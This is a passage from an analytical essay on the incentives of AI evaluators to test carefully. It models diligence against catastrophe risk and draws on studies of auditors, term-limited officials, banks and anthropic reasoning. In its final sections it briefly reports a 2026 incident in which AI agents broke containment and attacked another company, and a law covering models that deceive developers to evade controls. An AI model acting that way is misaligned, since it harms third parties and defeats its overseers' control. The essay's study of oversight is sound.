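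The American data contain one exception. Companies announced more restatements (corrections to published accounts) in the first two years after a new audit partner took over. If the new partners were finding errors their predecessors had missed, the audits in the predecessors' last years were worse than they looked. But the change of partner may also have caused some of the errors, and Gipper and colleagues found little support overall for the idea that a new partner's fresh look improves audits.

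They also mention that selection could hide slackening. An earlier summary of their work, in Chicago Booth's *2017–18 Year in Review*, reports that low-quality audits led to early changes of partner. The partners who reach the fifth year are then better, on average, than those who began the first, so average quality could hold steady even if each partner's work declined modestly.

Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, report that American companies' financial reporting was worse in the first two years with a new audit partner than in the last two with the old one, especially at larger clients. A study of compulsory rotation in Taiwan by Chi and colleagues (2009), also described by Winn, found no significant effect on abnormal accruals, the part of a company's profit that rests on accounting estimates and looks unusual for a company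 of its kind. This is weak evidence of steady effort, because the measure is crude and a partner could do much less work without changing it.

In Italy, a short horizon does seem to go with poorer audit work. Italian rules limit an accounting firm to nine years with a client and a partner to seven, so a partner who takes over after the first has served seven years may have only two before the firm must leave. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality among clients whose partner had the shorter horizon. They had predicted this, reasoning that a partner with less time has less reason to get to know the client, learns too little from the previous partner, and faces too little monitoring by a successor.

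But a partner who has only two years with a client is also new to that client the whole time, and Litt and colleagues' results suggest that inexperience alone could produce much of the difference. To separate the effect of inexperience from that of a short horizon, researchers would have to compare the first two years of short-horizon partners with those of partners who expect to stay for seven.

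### When a colleague reads the file

A successor can restrain a departing tester more effectively than customers can. Customers usually learn of carelessness only if it leads to a missed danger that later comes to light, but a successor reading the file may notice a skipped test even if there was no danger. In the earlier illustration, a tester with no future business must have about 18.5 to lose before fear of blame outweighs the saving of 1 from carelessness. If a successor notices and reports a skipped test one time in five, the tester needs only 1/(0.9 × 0.2), or about 5.6, to lose. The tester must still have something to lose after leaving, such as a professional licence, a good reference or a pension that the employer can withhold.

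The successor also has to be willing to report the predecessor's misconduct. Basu and Shekhar (2017), in *What's in a Name?*, model this in an accounting firm over two periods. In the first, a client presses the partner for a favourable report. In the second, a different partner may take over and may discover that the first one gave in. A successor who reports the first partner has to go through an internal inquiry and may be shunned afterwards.

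Until 2017, American audit reports carried the firm's name but not the partner's. If one partner did bad work, investors thought less of all the firm's partners, so the partner who took over the audit had a reason to expose the culprit and protect their own reputation. Reports now name the partner. In the model, this gives partners more reason to do good work themselves, but a colleague's failure no longer damages the successor's reputation, so the successor has less reason to report it. Audit quality could rise or fall overall. Basu and Shekhar suggest more outside inspection, higher audit fees, or making the culprit pay a penalty to the partner who reported them.

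The trade-off comes from a model without data, but it could easily arise in AI evaluation. If reports named individual testers, each would have more of their own reputation at stake and less reason to report a former colleague. AI testing is also a small field, so the person reading a file may soon apply for a job with the person who wrote it.

A successor is also a limited check because they arrive after the report has gone out. Basu and Shekhar compare this with the engagement quality reviewer, a second partner who must examine the main judgements in an American audit before the firm issues its report and can therefore stop a bad one. The American firms in Gipper and colleagues' data also used "shadowing" to prepare for a change of partner. If the next partner follows the work while the current one is still in charge, they can object before the report is issued.

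### Partners about to retire

If the prospect of future business keeps auditors careful, retirement should have a stronger effect than rotation, because a retiring partner gives up all clients at once. Kuo and Lin (2025), in *Auditor partners' decision behaviors before retirement*, found that partners in Taiwan who were near retirement accepted less risky new clients than they had before, and that the quality of their work was similar to earlier in their careers. Industry specialists took on riskier clients before retirement, and their work was better than it had been earlier.

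The non-specialist partners' caution makes sense if they still had something to lose. A risky client could bring a lawsuit or scandal after they retired, when they would have no time left to recover. Partners with nothing at stake would have had no reason to avoid such clients.

The largest accounting firms make partners retire at between 55 and 62. Accounting Today's *older auditors are being forced out at firms* describes an American study that found that partners approaching that age did no worse work than younger partners, although they charged higher fees. Comparisons between old and young partners are flawed because firms promote and keep their better people. Older partners' experience could also make up for reduced effort. Other American data suggest that quality rises early in a partner's career and falls late, so the question remains open.

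### Chief executives and research spending

A chief executive who is about to retire and whose bonus depends on profit can gain by cutting research. Accounting rules generally charge research spending against profit immediately, while the benefits may take years to appear, so the cut can raise the bonus but leave the successor with fewer new products.

In a 1991 study of a sample of American companies with large, continuing research programmes, Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan found that chief executives spent less on research in their final years in office. The reduction was smaller where they owned more of the company's shares, which fits the theory, since the value of those shares depends on the company's future. Dechow and Sloan found no sign that poor company performance explained the cuts.

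Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman disputed this kind of result two years later. A company in trouble tends to cut spending and replace its boss, so research spending may fall before a departure even if the boss is not exploiting the last year. Murphy and Zimmerman examined how research, advertising, investment and accounting choices changed around the replacement of a chief executive, and concluded that poor performance explained most of the changes. Where departing executives seemed to be manipulating the figures, the company had usually been doing badly already. The eBay sellers who left after a complaint raised a similar problem.

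A planned retirement at a normal age is a better test than a dismissal because its date depends much less on the previous year's results. But older chief executives tend to run older companies, which may need less research, so researchers have to compare the same company over time. A modest change in one or two years is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Governors and mayors who cannot run again

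Term limits fix the date of departure by law, which removes the worry that bad performance caused the exit. In 1995, Timothy Besley and Anne Case used them to study American governors from 1950 to 1986, comparing those who could stand again with those who had reached their state's limit. Taxes and spending were higher under governors who could not stand again, but only if they were Democrats, and state incomes were lower when the limit applied. Higher taxes are not a sign of laziness, and some voters may have wanted them. The result shows that governors behaved differently when re-election was impossible, but it is weaker evidence of how hard they worked.

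The comparison also mixes the effect of incentives with those of selection and experience. In a state with a two-term limit, every governor in the last term has already won re-election, so voters have removed some of the worst. Second-term governors also have more experience. Both should make final terms look better, which could hide a loss of effort.

James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose separated the effects of incentives from those of selection and experience in 2011 by using the fact that some states had allowed governors only one term and others two. First-term governors who could run again differed from those who could not mainly in their incentives. Governors serving a single permitted term differed from those serving a second and final term mainly in selection and experience, since neither group could run again. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing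 costs were lower, under governors who could run again. The same was true of re-elected governors compared with first-term ones. Incentives and selection worked in opposite directions in a final second term, which helps explain why the effect of term limits had seemed to disappear over time.

Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) measured misconduct more directly, among Brazilian mayors, who can serve only two terms in a row. They used reports from federal audits of how almost 500 towns had used federal money. The government chose the towns by public lottery, so auditors did not simply pick places they already suspected. Mayors who could still be re-elected misappropriated 27 per cent less money than mayors in their last term.

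The audit lottery did not determine which mayors were in their second term, and those mayors might have been unusually good politicians or had more time to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and also accounted for political experience. The second-term mayors still stole more. This is probably the strongest evidence of a last-period problem in real working life, although stealing public money is a more deliberate act than testing something less thoroughly.

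### When an end effect appears

In Brazil, the gap in corruption between first-term and last-term mayors was larger in towns where the courts were less likely to punish corruption and where people had less access to information. In a later study of the same audit programme, Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made legal action 20 per cent more likely. They attribute most of the reduction to consequences other than losing votes. A mayor who will never face the voters again may still fear prosecution, just as Winn's departing auditors planned more hours when they expected inspectors.

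A later career can have a similar effect. James Brickley, Jeffrey Coles and James Linck found in 1999 that retired American chief executives were more likely to sit on company boards if their firms had performed well under them. Someone who wants such a seat has a reason to perform well until the last day. The effect depends on who controls the next job. The Chinese partners who returned to old clients treated them gently, and an AI tester who hopes to join a developer could have the same reason to avoid offending it.

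The evidence is thinnest on professional norms. None of these studies measured what auditors or officials believed they owed to the public. A strong norm could explain why partners near retirement keep working steadily, but so could colleagues' reviews, fear of lawsuits and long experience. The auditors Winn studied seem to have shared a norm against slackening before leaving, since most said departing partners would work at least as hard as usual. Yet they still planned to spend less time on the client they were leaving.

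## What changes when the missed danger itself ends the market?

The auditors and mayors who behaved well near the end of a job usually still had someone to fear after they left, such as a prosecutor or a successor who would read the file. A missed danger that ended the market would remove those people, but it would also destroy the evaluator's own future. We have to include both effects in the diligence condition to find out whether the evaluator has more reason to be careful or less.

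### Adding catastrophe to the condition

In the simple condition, c ≤ δ × Δ × d × V, an evaluator that misses a danger loses its future business, V, only if someone discovers the miss and blames the evaluator, which happens with probability d. A court might add a penalty, F, such as damages or a criminal sentence, but also only after discovery. The expected loss from a miss that doesn't end the market is therefore d(V + F).

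If a miss ends the market, the evaluator is certain to lose V but does not pay F, because nobody is left to collect it. If κ is the share of misses that end the market, the expected loss from a miss is κV + (1 − κ)d(V + F).

The market may also end for reasons the evaluator does not control, with probability h per period (the background hazard). Careful and careless evaluators then lose everything alike, so care makes a difference only in the remaining 1 − h of cases. The full condition is

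c ≤ δ(1 − h) × Δ × [κV + (1 − κ)d(V + F)]

The hazard h also lowers V, because the market may end before later profits are earned. If a careful evaluator earns 2 per period, V = 2/(1 − δ(1 − h)), which is 20 when δ = 0.9 and h = 0.

The table below shows the expected future loss from carelessness, which the evaluator compares with the saving of 1. It uses the earlier illustration, with Δ = 0.1, d = 0.5 and no background hazard.

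| Share of misses that end the market (κ) | No further penalty (F = 0) | F = 20 | F = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 2.70 |
| 25% | 1.13 | 1.80 | 2.48 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 1.80 | 2.25 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

Even with no further penalty, the threat of catastrophe makes the evaluator more careful. This is because a market-ending miss always puts it out of business, while half of all survivable misses go unpunished. Being careful becomes profitable once more than 11 per cent of misses would end the market.

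If a court can take 40 from a careless evaluator, the threat of catastrophe has the opposite effect. It lowers the expected loss from 2.7 to 1.8, because the catastrophe would remove the court as well. Taking care is still worthwhile in this example, but only because it costs little. If care cost 2 (with the evaluator still earning 2 per period after that cost), it would no longer be worthwhile once more than about 78 per cent of misses ended the market.

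The two effects cancel when F = V(1 − d)/d, which is 20 here. If an evaluator has little to fear from courts today, their disappearance removes little deterrence. For example, when misses are hard to trace, d is small, so F must be very large before catastrophe weakens the incentive.

These results depend on customers and courts disappearing together. A disaster might instead lead governments to ban advanced AI development while courts kept working. The evaluator would then lose V for certain and might still have to pay F, so with F = 40 the expected loss would be 0.9 × 0.1 × (20 + 0.5 × 40) = 3.6, the highest figure so far. Some disasters short of a collapse would do more damage than anyone could pay for, so F could never exceed what the evaluator owns unless it included a prison sentence.

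### Sharing the fate of the people you protect

When a missed danger would end the market, the evaluator has a reason to be careful even if nobody would trace the miss to its work. Economists would call this motive self-preservation. An aircraft inspector on the ground has to worry about a crash only if someone traces it to a bad inspection, but a pilot checks the plane before take-off because the pilot would be in the crash. The κV term doesn't include d because self-preservation, unlike reputation, doesn't depend on what other people find out.

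Self-preservation is also less vulnerable to the last-period problem. V counts only what the evaluator's business is worth above its next best option, so V is zero in the last engagement before a planned closure. But a catastrophe would also take away the next best option, which could include the staff's other jobs, savings and lives. Suppose these are worth 20. If every miss would end the market, carelessness in the last engagement has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8, so the evaluator is still better off being careful. Customers who understood this would have some reason to trust the evaluator's last report, so the planned closure need not lead to misconduct in earlier engagements.

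The illustration exaggerates the risk. It assumes that one careless evaluator has a 10 per cent chance of ending the market in every period, which hardly anyone believes. At one chance in a thousand, the expected loss of business is 0.9 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.018, less than a fiftieth of the saving from carelessness. V would have to be more than 1,100 times the cost of a careful test for the expected loss to match that saving.

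The staff might value their own lives enough to test carefully. If they value their survival at 1,000 times the cost of a careful test, an extra one-in-900 risk of dying is enough to make them careful. But this motive works only on people who believe in the risk, and testers who think talk of catastrophe is exaggerated are probably more likely than others to cut corners in the first place.

### The harm to everyone else

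The right side of the condition leaves out harm to anyone but the evaluator. If every miss would end the market and V is 20, the evaluator gains from care only if carelessness adds at least a 1 in 18 chance of catastrophe. Suppose the harm to the world from a catastrophe would be a million times the cost of a careful test. The public would then want the test done whenever skipping it added more than about a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe. For any added risk between those two levels, the evaluator would skip a test that the public would want done.

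A larger catastrophe would not make the evaluator more careful either, because the evaluator would lose the same V whether the disaster wrecked its own country's institutions or every country's.

The same gap limits what insurers can do. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Weil (2026) argues that developers should carry liability insurance, so that the company judging the danger also pays for the harm. He accepts that this would not work for the most extreme risks. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than any private insurer could pay, and in some disasters the legal system might not function. For risks like these, Weil writes, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

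Testers who care about other people have more at stake than is included in the formula, but it would be reckless to rely on every tester caring enough, especially since developers can choose whom to invite.

### If the market may end anyway

An evaluator has less reason to protect its future business if it expects a catastrophe to end the market whatever it does. In the illustration, if every miss ends the market and F is zero, care stops being profitable once the background hazard exceeds about 7.4 per cent per period. The limit was almost the same in the earlier illustration for an evaluator whose misses were always discovered, because in both cases the evaluator loses its business after any miss.

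If a period is a year, 7.4 per cent is a very pessimistic forecast, implying a 54 per cent chance that the market will end within ten years for reasons outside the evaluator's control. An evaluator who puts that chance at 20 per cent still expects to lose about 1.47 by being careless, so ordinary pessimism does not remove the incentive to be careful.

A more serious threat comes from other evaluators, because their mistakes can also end the market. Suppose two evaluators test different systems, and a careless test by either has a 10 per cent chance of ending the market. If each expects the other to be careful, the expected loss from carelessness is 1.8 and both take care. An evaluator that expects the other to be careless faces a background hazard of 10 per cent. This roughly halves the value of its future, so the expected loss from its own carelessness drops to about 0.9 and it is careless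 too. The same two evaluators can therefore both be careful or both be careless, depending on what they expect of each other.

This could not happen through reputation alone. A careful evaluator may well gain customers from a rival's careless work if the market survives the miss, but a miss that ends the market puts them both out of business.

### When someone else would catch it

Δ, the extra chance of a missed danger when testing is careless, also depends on what other people do. A developer tests its own systems, may hire several evaluators, and may monitor a system after release. If these safeguards would catch some of the dangers that a careless evaluator missed, carelessness is less likely to end the market. In the illustration, where every danger that goes uncaught ends the market, careful testing is no longer the more profitable choice once the other safeguards would catch more than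 44 per cent of the dangers an evaluator misses. Each evaluator can reason this way about the others, so two tests may give much less than twice the protection of one.

Reputation can partly solve this problem. Suppose a second evaluator would catch half the dangers that the first one misses. The prospect of catastrophe then gives the first evaluator an incentive of only 0.9, slightly too little to make care worthwhile. But each catch by the second evaluator also proves that the first one missed a danger. If at least one in nine such catches leads customers to abandon the first evaluator, care becomes worthwhile again. This works only if customers hear about the catch, so a developer that quietly fixes the problem gives the first evaluator no reason to do better.

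The evaluator must also have some influence over what the developer does. If the developer would release the system despite a warning, a thorough test doesn't prevent the catastrophe. If the developer ignores half of all warnings, the fear of a market-ending miss is again worth 0.9. Reputation also works differently when a warning is ignored, because the evaluator can point to its report afterwards if the disaster was survivable.

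### Careful about the wrong dangers

So far the evaluator has chosen only between careful and careless testing, but in practice it may be able to work hard on one kind of danger and neglect another. Suppose it can run two separate tests, each costing 0.5. Skipping one adds a 5 per cent chance of a survivable miss, for which a court could take 40. Skipping the other adds a 1 per cent chance of a market-ending miss. The evaluator's expected losses from skipping them are 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.35 and 0.9 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.18. Only the first is more than the cost of a test, so the evaluator tests for the survivable danger and skips the test for the market-ending one.

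If a single piece of work costing 1 covers both dangers, the expected losses add up to 1.53 and the evaluator does the work. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much the two kinds of testing overlap. Weil argues that the overlap is large, at least for a developer's precautions, because protection against theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring reduce both ordinary losses and extreme risks. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports his view, since it exposed weak safeguards and a failure to contain AI agents, both of which would also matter in a much worse event.

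The overlap is probably smaller for evaluators. Someone checking whether a system could help a terrorist make a pathogen needs biologists and special tests, and those would reveal little about whether the same system gives bad financial advice. So the threat of ordinary lawsuits might not improve the biological tests at all.

### Banks with something to lose

The closest parallel in economics is banking. A bank that takes reckless risks may fail and lose its licence, along with the future profit the licence would have brought. Economists call the value of that profit the bank's charter value or franchise value, and it plays the same role as V.

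*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models a bank that chooses between a prudent investment and a gamble. The gamble has a lower average return but pays the bank more if it succeeds. If it fails, depositors or their insurers bear the loss, and the regulator closes the bank. The bank therefore invests prudently only if the extra profit it expects from gambling is no larger than its discounted franchise value multiplied by the chance of losing it.

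Suppose a bank holds 100 in deposits and pays 4 per cent interest. A prudent investment earns 6 per cent, for a profit of 2 per year. A gamble earns 10 per cent four times out of five and loses 20 per cent otherwise, so its average return is only 4 per cent. The bank's expected profit from gambling is still 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, because someone else pays when it fails. Gambling therefore adds 2.8 to this year's expected profit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the franchise is worth 20, and a 20 per cent chance of losing it next year costs 0.2 × 0.9 × 20 = 3.6. This is more than the 2.8 gain, so the bank chooses the prudent investment.

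If competition for depositors pushes the interest rate up to 5 per cent, the prudent profit drops to 1 and the franchise is worth only 10. Gambling then brings an expected gain of 3 and an expected loss of 1.8, so the bank gambles. Hellmann and colleagues argue that removing controls on interest rates can cause banking crises in this way. The American savings and loan crisis, which cost an estimated $180 billion, followed the abolition of one such control.

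Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether competition had reduced the charter values of American banks and led them to take more risk. The working paper version used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. According to Hellmann and colleagues, Keeley found a direct relationship between reforms that increased competition, the fall in charter values and the bank failures of the 1980s. However, recession and very high interest rates in those years could have damaged both charter values and bank safety, and later research has had mixed results.

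*Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a partly conflicting model, in which thinner profits bring a bank closer to failure and it may respond by choosing safer loans. This resembles the finding that airlines in poor financial health lost fewer bags. Competition still makes banks less stable overall in the model, because thin margins leave them less able to absorb losses.

The theory applies fairly directly to evaluators. Developers that play evaluators off against each other to lower the price of testing would reduce V, so evaluators would fear both kinds of miss less. News about the future can also reduce V. *Franchise Value and the Dynamics of Financial Liberalization* (2002) points out that a bank's franchise loses value as soon as a government announces future reforms, so the bank may become less prudent before the reforms take effect. If a government announced that it would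 take over all AI testing after five more periods, V in the illustration would immediately fall from 20 to about 8.2, the value of five more periods of profit from careful work. Careless work would then be more profitable than careful work, even if every miss ended the market.

Hellmann and colleagues also found that forcing banks to hold more capital puts more of the owners' money at risk, but is expensive and so reduces the franchise value that had kept them prudent. Liability insurance could similarly reduce the future profits that give an evaluator a reason to be careful. Suppose a law exposes the evaluator to a penalty of 40, and it has to spend 1 per period on cover, which halves its profit and cuts V to 10. If the insurer makes the evaluator bear the full penalty through later premiums, the incentive to avoid a survivable miss is worth 2.25, well above the cost of care. The incentive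 to avoid a market-ending miss falls from 1.8 to 0.9, which no longer covers the cost of care.

The comparison with banks is limited because a reckless bank usually brings down only itself and perhaps some other banks, and the regulator remains to close it. Evidence from banks can therefore show that people protect a valuable future when their own conduct threatens it, but not how they behave when failure would also remove the regulator.

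### Models in which conduct ends the game

In some game theory models of inspection, one player's conduct can end the relationship, though usually because the inspector catches someone. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov 2026), a firm decides each period whether to break a rule, and an inspector decides how hard to try to audit it. If an audit catches a violation, the relationship ends and neither side earns anything more. The firm fears this partly because it would lose the chance to profit from later violations.

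The firm doesn't know whether the inspector is able to audit often or is permanently under-resourced, and each period without an audit makes it think the second is more likely. Suppose an able inspector at full effort audits half the time, an under-resourced one audits a tenth of the time, and the firm initially thinks the two types equally likely. After five periods without an audit, the firm is 95 per cent sure that the inspector is under-resourced and puts the chance of an audit at only 12 per cent. Lukyanov shows that, under certain conditions, a long enough run without audits leads every firm that would consider breaking the rule to break it, even though an able inspector is by then trying as hard as it can.

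Similarly, a developer that sees only superficial tests may conclude that its evaluator lacks the staff to find anything, and so take less care itself. But Lukyanov's model ends when the inspector succeeds, whereas an AI market would end because the inspector had failed.

The model is more useful for working out what an outsider can learn from a relationship's survival. Suppose half of all firms never break the rule and the rest always do, and half of all inspectors are hampered. If an audit catches a violation 80 per cent of the time, 66 per cent of the rule-breakers with hampered inspectors are still in business after five periods, compared with 8 per cent of those with able inspectors. Almost nine in ten of the surviving rule-breakers therefore have a hampered inspector. Yet rule-breakers with hampered inspectors make up 24 per cent of all survivors, slightly less than their original 25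 per cent, because the honest firms have all survived too. To tell a good record from one that looks clean because there were few audits, an outsider would need to know which periods had included an audit, not just that the firm was still in business.

### What a clean record shows

An evaluator that has worked for ten periods without a catastrophe might cite that record as proof of its diligence. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a catastrophe would have been if the evaluator had been careless.

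Suppose customers initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that the evaluator is diligent, and a diligent evaluator never causes a market-ending miss. If a careless evaluator would end the market with probability 0.1 in each period, the market would survive ten periods with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. After ten periods of survival, Bayes' rule raises the customers' belief that the evaluator is diligent to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35) = 74 per cent. If the probability were instead 0.001 per period, the market would survive ten periods 99 per cent of the time under a careless evaluator, so the belief would rise only to 50.25 per cent and would take more than 1,000 periods to reach 74 per cent. The background hazard doesn't affect these beliefs, because the market is equally likely to have escaped other disasters under either kind of evaluator.

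When carelessness is very unlikely to end the market, an evaluator has little to fear from being careless, and customers can learn almost nothing from the market's survival about whether the evaluator was careful.

### The anthropic shadow

A more fundamental objection to learning from survival is that if the evaluator's carelessness had killed everyone, nobody would be left to examine its record. Anyone who can examine the record will find no such catastrophe in it, so perhaps a clean record proves nothing.

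*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes this kind of argument about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The title refers to disasters that we could never find in our past, because any that severe and recent would have prevented our existence.

In the simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues, a disaster happens in some long period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Half the time there is no disaster, and in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 per cent of cases humanity survives one. So among the histories that contain surviving observers, the share with a disaster is 0.05/0.55, or one in 11. The true chance is one in two, 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as Q falls toward zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability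 estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

If this argument is right, customers should not count survival in the evaluator's favour when a miss would have killed everyone. The argument would be weaker for a disaster that destroyed courts and governments but left people alive, since the survivors would know it had happened.

### Why survival still counts

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning is mistaken. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth and wants to know how often supervolcanoes erupt, and Jill, who lives on Mars and studies Earth's history. A fatal eruption would have prevented Jack's existence but not Jill's. Jill can clearly learn from the survival of life on Earth. Jack knows the same history and the same facts about how eruptions work, so Thomas concludes that he should believe what Jill believes, even though he could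 not have observed a history with a fatal eruption.

The fact that people are still here is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, even though no one can ever find an extinction in their own past. The anthropic shadow seems to make that past uninformative, just as someone who catches only large fish with a net full of six-inch holes learns little about small ones. But Thomas points out that the net itself may be evidence, as people's survival is. If someone who knew the pond had designed the net to catch every fish in it, the large holes would suggest that there were no small fish.

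The factor of 5.5 is correct, but Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues draw the wrong lesson from it. Suppose Jack knows that there have been 11 generations and one eruption, and that one eruption in ten leaves survivors. He compares two possible eruption rates, one in two generations and one in 11. The survival of life favours the lower rate by a factor of about 280, because eruptions at the higher rate would almost certainly have killed everyone by now. Given that life survived, finding one eruption favours the higher rate by a factor of about 4. Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by a factor of about 72, the same figure Jack would get by treating eruptions as ordinary coin tosses. People who correct the historical rate upwards take account of the number of eruptions survivors would see but forget that survival itself is evidence for a lower rate.

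We can treat the evaluator's record in the same way. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds like ours, half with a diligent evaluator and half with a careless one, and that each world with a careless evaluator has a 10 per cent chance of ending in each period. After ten periods, all 500 worlds with a diligent evaluator remain, along with about 174 of the others. People in the surviving worlds who believed their evaluator was diligent would be right 74 per cent of the time. An observer on Mars watching one of the surviving worlds would reach the same figure.

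Thomas admits that his argument rests on a disputed principle, that someone who knows the chance of an event should normally believe in it to that degree. He develops this view in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021). Other philosophers would start from a person who does not yet know who or when they are. If this person thinks the world is equally likely to contain 10 people or 100, learning which person they are makes the smaller world ten times as likely as the larger, because they had a one in ten chance of being that person in the smaller world and a one in 100 chance in the larger. A careless evaluator makes a short history more likely, so on this view a customer's own place in history could count against the evaluator and outweigh ten safe periods, which favour diligence by a factor of only 2.9.

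Thomas's position seems better for this purpose. It would be strange if the right verdict on an evaluator's work depended on guesses about how many people will ever live, and nobody judges ordinary inspectors that way. But his conclusion does not make a clean record strong evidence, because it only restores the ordinary calculation, which gives 50.25 per cent if carelessness is unlikely to end the market.

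### Near misses tell customers more

Another weakness of survival as a guide to evaluators is that they all survive together. If a developer has hired two evaluators, ten safe periods raise customers' confidence in both by the same amount. Reputation is supposed to let customers reward the careful evaluator and leave the careless one, but they can't use the absence of catastrophe to tell the two apart.

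Near misses do help customers tell diligent evaluators from careless ones, and they happen more often than catastrophes. Suppose a careless evaluator's clients have a near miss in 5 per cent of periods and a diligent one's in 1 per cent. Ten periods without a near miss would raise a customer's belief that an evaluator is diligent from 50 to 60 per cent, much more than survival does when the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. One near miss would lower that belief from 50 to 17 per cent. If Thomas is right, customers also should not scale up the number of near misses to allow for catastrophes that nobody could have lived to record.

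After a near miss, customers and courts also still exist and can respond. But the near miss can affect an evaluator's reputation only if the developer discloses it and someone finds out which evaluator tested the system and what the evaluator reported.

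## Who could punish an AI evaluator today, and would they outlast the failure?

Even when people can trace a miss to an evaluator, someone must have the power to punish the evaluator. In late 2026, only the developer that invited the evaluator has much power to do so. Illinois, California and Connecticut passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, but the main provisions take effect between 2027 and 2029, and the fines in the Illinois law apply to developers.

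### What a developer can do to its evaluator

A developer can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note that developers decide who can use their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

Even a developer that wanted accurate work would find it hard to tell when an evaluator deserved blame. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-level scale by how much confidence they justify, and put the best current practice at the lowest level. At the lower levels, testers depend heavily on what the company tells them, so an evaluator that missed a danger can say it never saw the relevant material. Developers also keep adjusting their models and the surrounding software, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The evaluator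 can then say that the system that did the harm was not the one it tested. Because both excuses will sometimes be true, a careless evaluator can use them too, which lowers d, the chance of discovery and blame.

Better contracts would make these excuses harder to use. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when they no longer hold, so that outsiders could check whether the system had changed. Deeper access helps with the other excuse, since the METR employees with staff-level access at Anthropic could not easily claim that the company had withheld information from them. But their right to publish one report does not guarantee that they will be invited to write another.

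If an evaluator missed a danger, the developer could go out of business even if customers, regulators and courts all survived. Weil points out that the largest harms AI might cause far exceed an AI company's liquidation value. A bankrupt developer could not drop its evaluator, but the evaluator would still lose the client. Since only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, losing one could remove a good part of V, even if nobody blamed the evaluator.

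### Customers and funders

The companies and people who buy a developer's products could in theory insist on a strict tester. Weil compares them with buyers of products certified by Underwriters Laboratories, a safety certifier that manufacturers pay. He argues that its tests stay rigorous because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want reliable certification. But much of the risk from advanced AI falls on outsiders. If a rogue model attacks a company that is neither its developer nor its user, the developer's customers may lose nothing, so they have little reason to pay more for careful testing.

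This is less true of a hospital or bank that lets an AI agent run its own systems, since it would be among the first to suffer if the agent misbehaved. But such a customer would mostly want tests for errors and data leaks, and would gain little from paying to learn whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen. It also can't judge the tests very well. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes test scores as stand-ins for abilities that customers cannot assess directly. A disappointed customer can leave the developer but can't fire the evaluator, because it never hired the evaluator.

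Charitable funders have more direct power over nonprofit evaluators. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as a more independent resource than free use of a company's models, because the company can withdraw that use at any time, while a grant normally lasts its full term. But a grant also ends on a known date. A funder that reviews the work before renewing can keep an evaluator careful until then, if the funder can recognise careful work.

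### Illinois will require audits but fine only developers

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 2028, companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

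The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, mainly by publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and following it. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a developer had followed its plan even though an evaluator working under that plan had missed a danger. But the plan must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, so an auditor might notice that an evaluator's tests were superficial, as a new audit partner might when reading a predecessor's file.

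The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's Attorney General can seek them, and only from developers. A developer that hired an obviously incompetent auditor might be liable for having no proper audit, which gives developers some reason to choose competent auditors. But a first fine could never exceed 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

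The Act does more to help people trace bad work. The audit report must list the people involved, describe their methods and carry the lead auditor's signature, and the developer must keep a complete copy while the model is in use and for five years afterward. The published version will omit confidential passages, and developers may make the same kinds of redaction in the copy they give the Attorney General.

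Near misses will be harder to follow. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours, but most of the events on the list involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual summaries that begin in 2029 will be anonymous, so customers choosing between evaluators could not learn which developer had a near miss, though officials could.

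The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how narrow this duty is. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, but nobody was killed or injured, so a similar event would probably be reportable under the Act only if the agents also deceived their developer in the way the law describes. The break-in is also a poor guide to how a missed danger would come to light, because the agents attacked during a test and investigators knew where to look. A danger that an evaluator overlooked might cause harm a year later, after the developer had changed the model several times.

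### California can remove an auditor from the market

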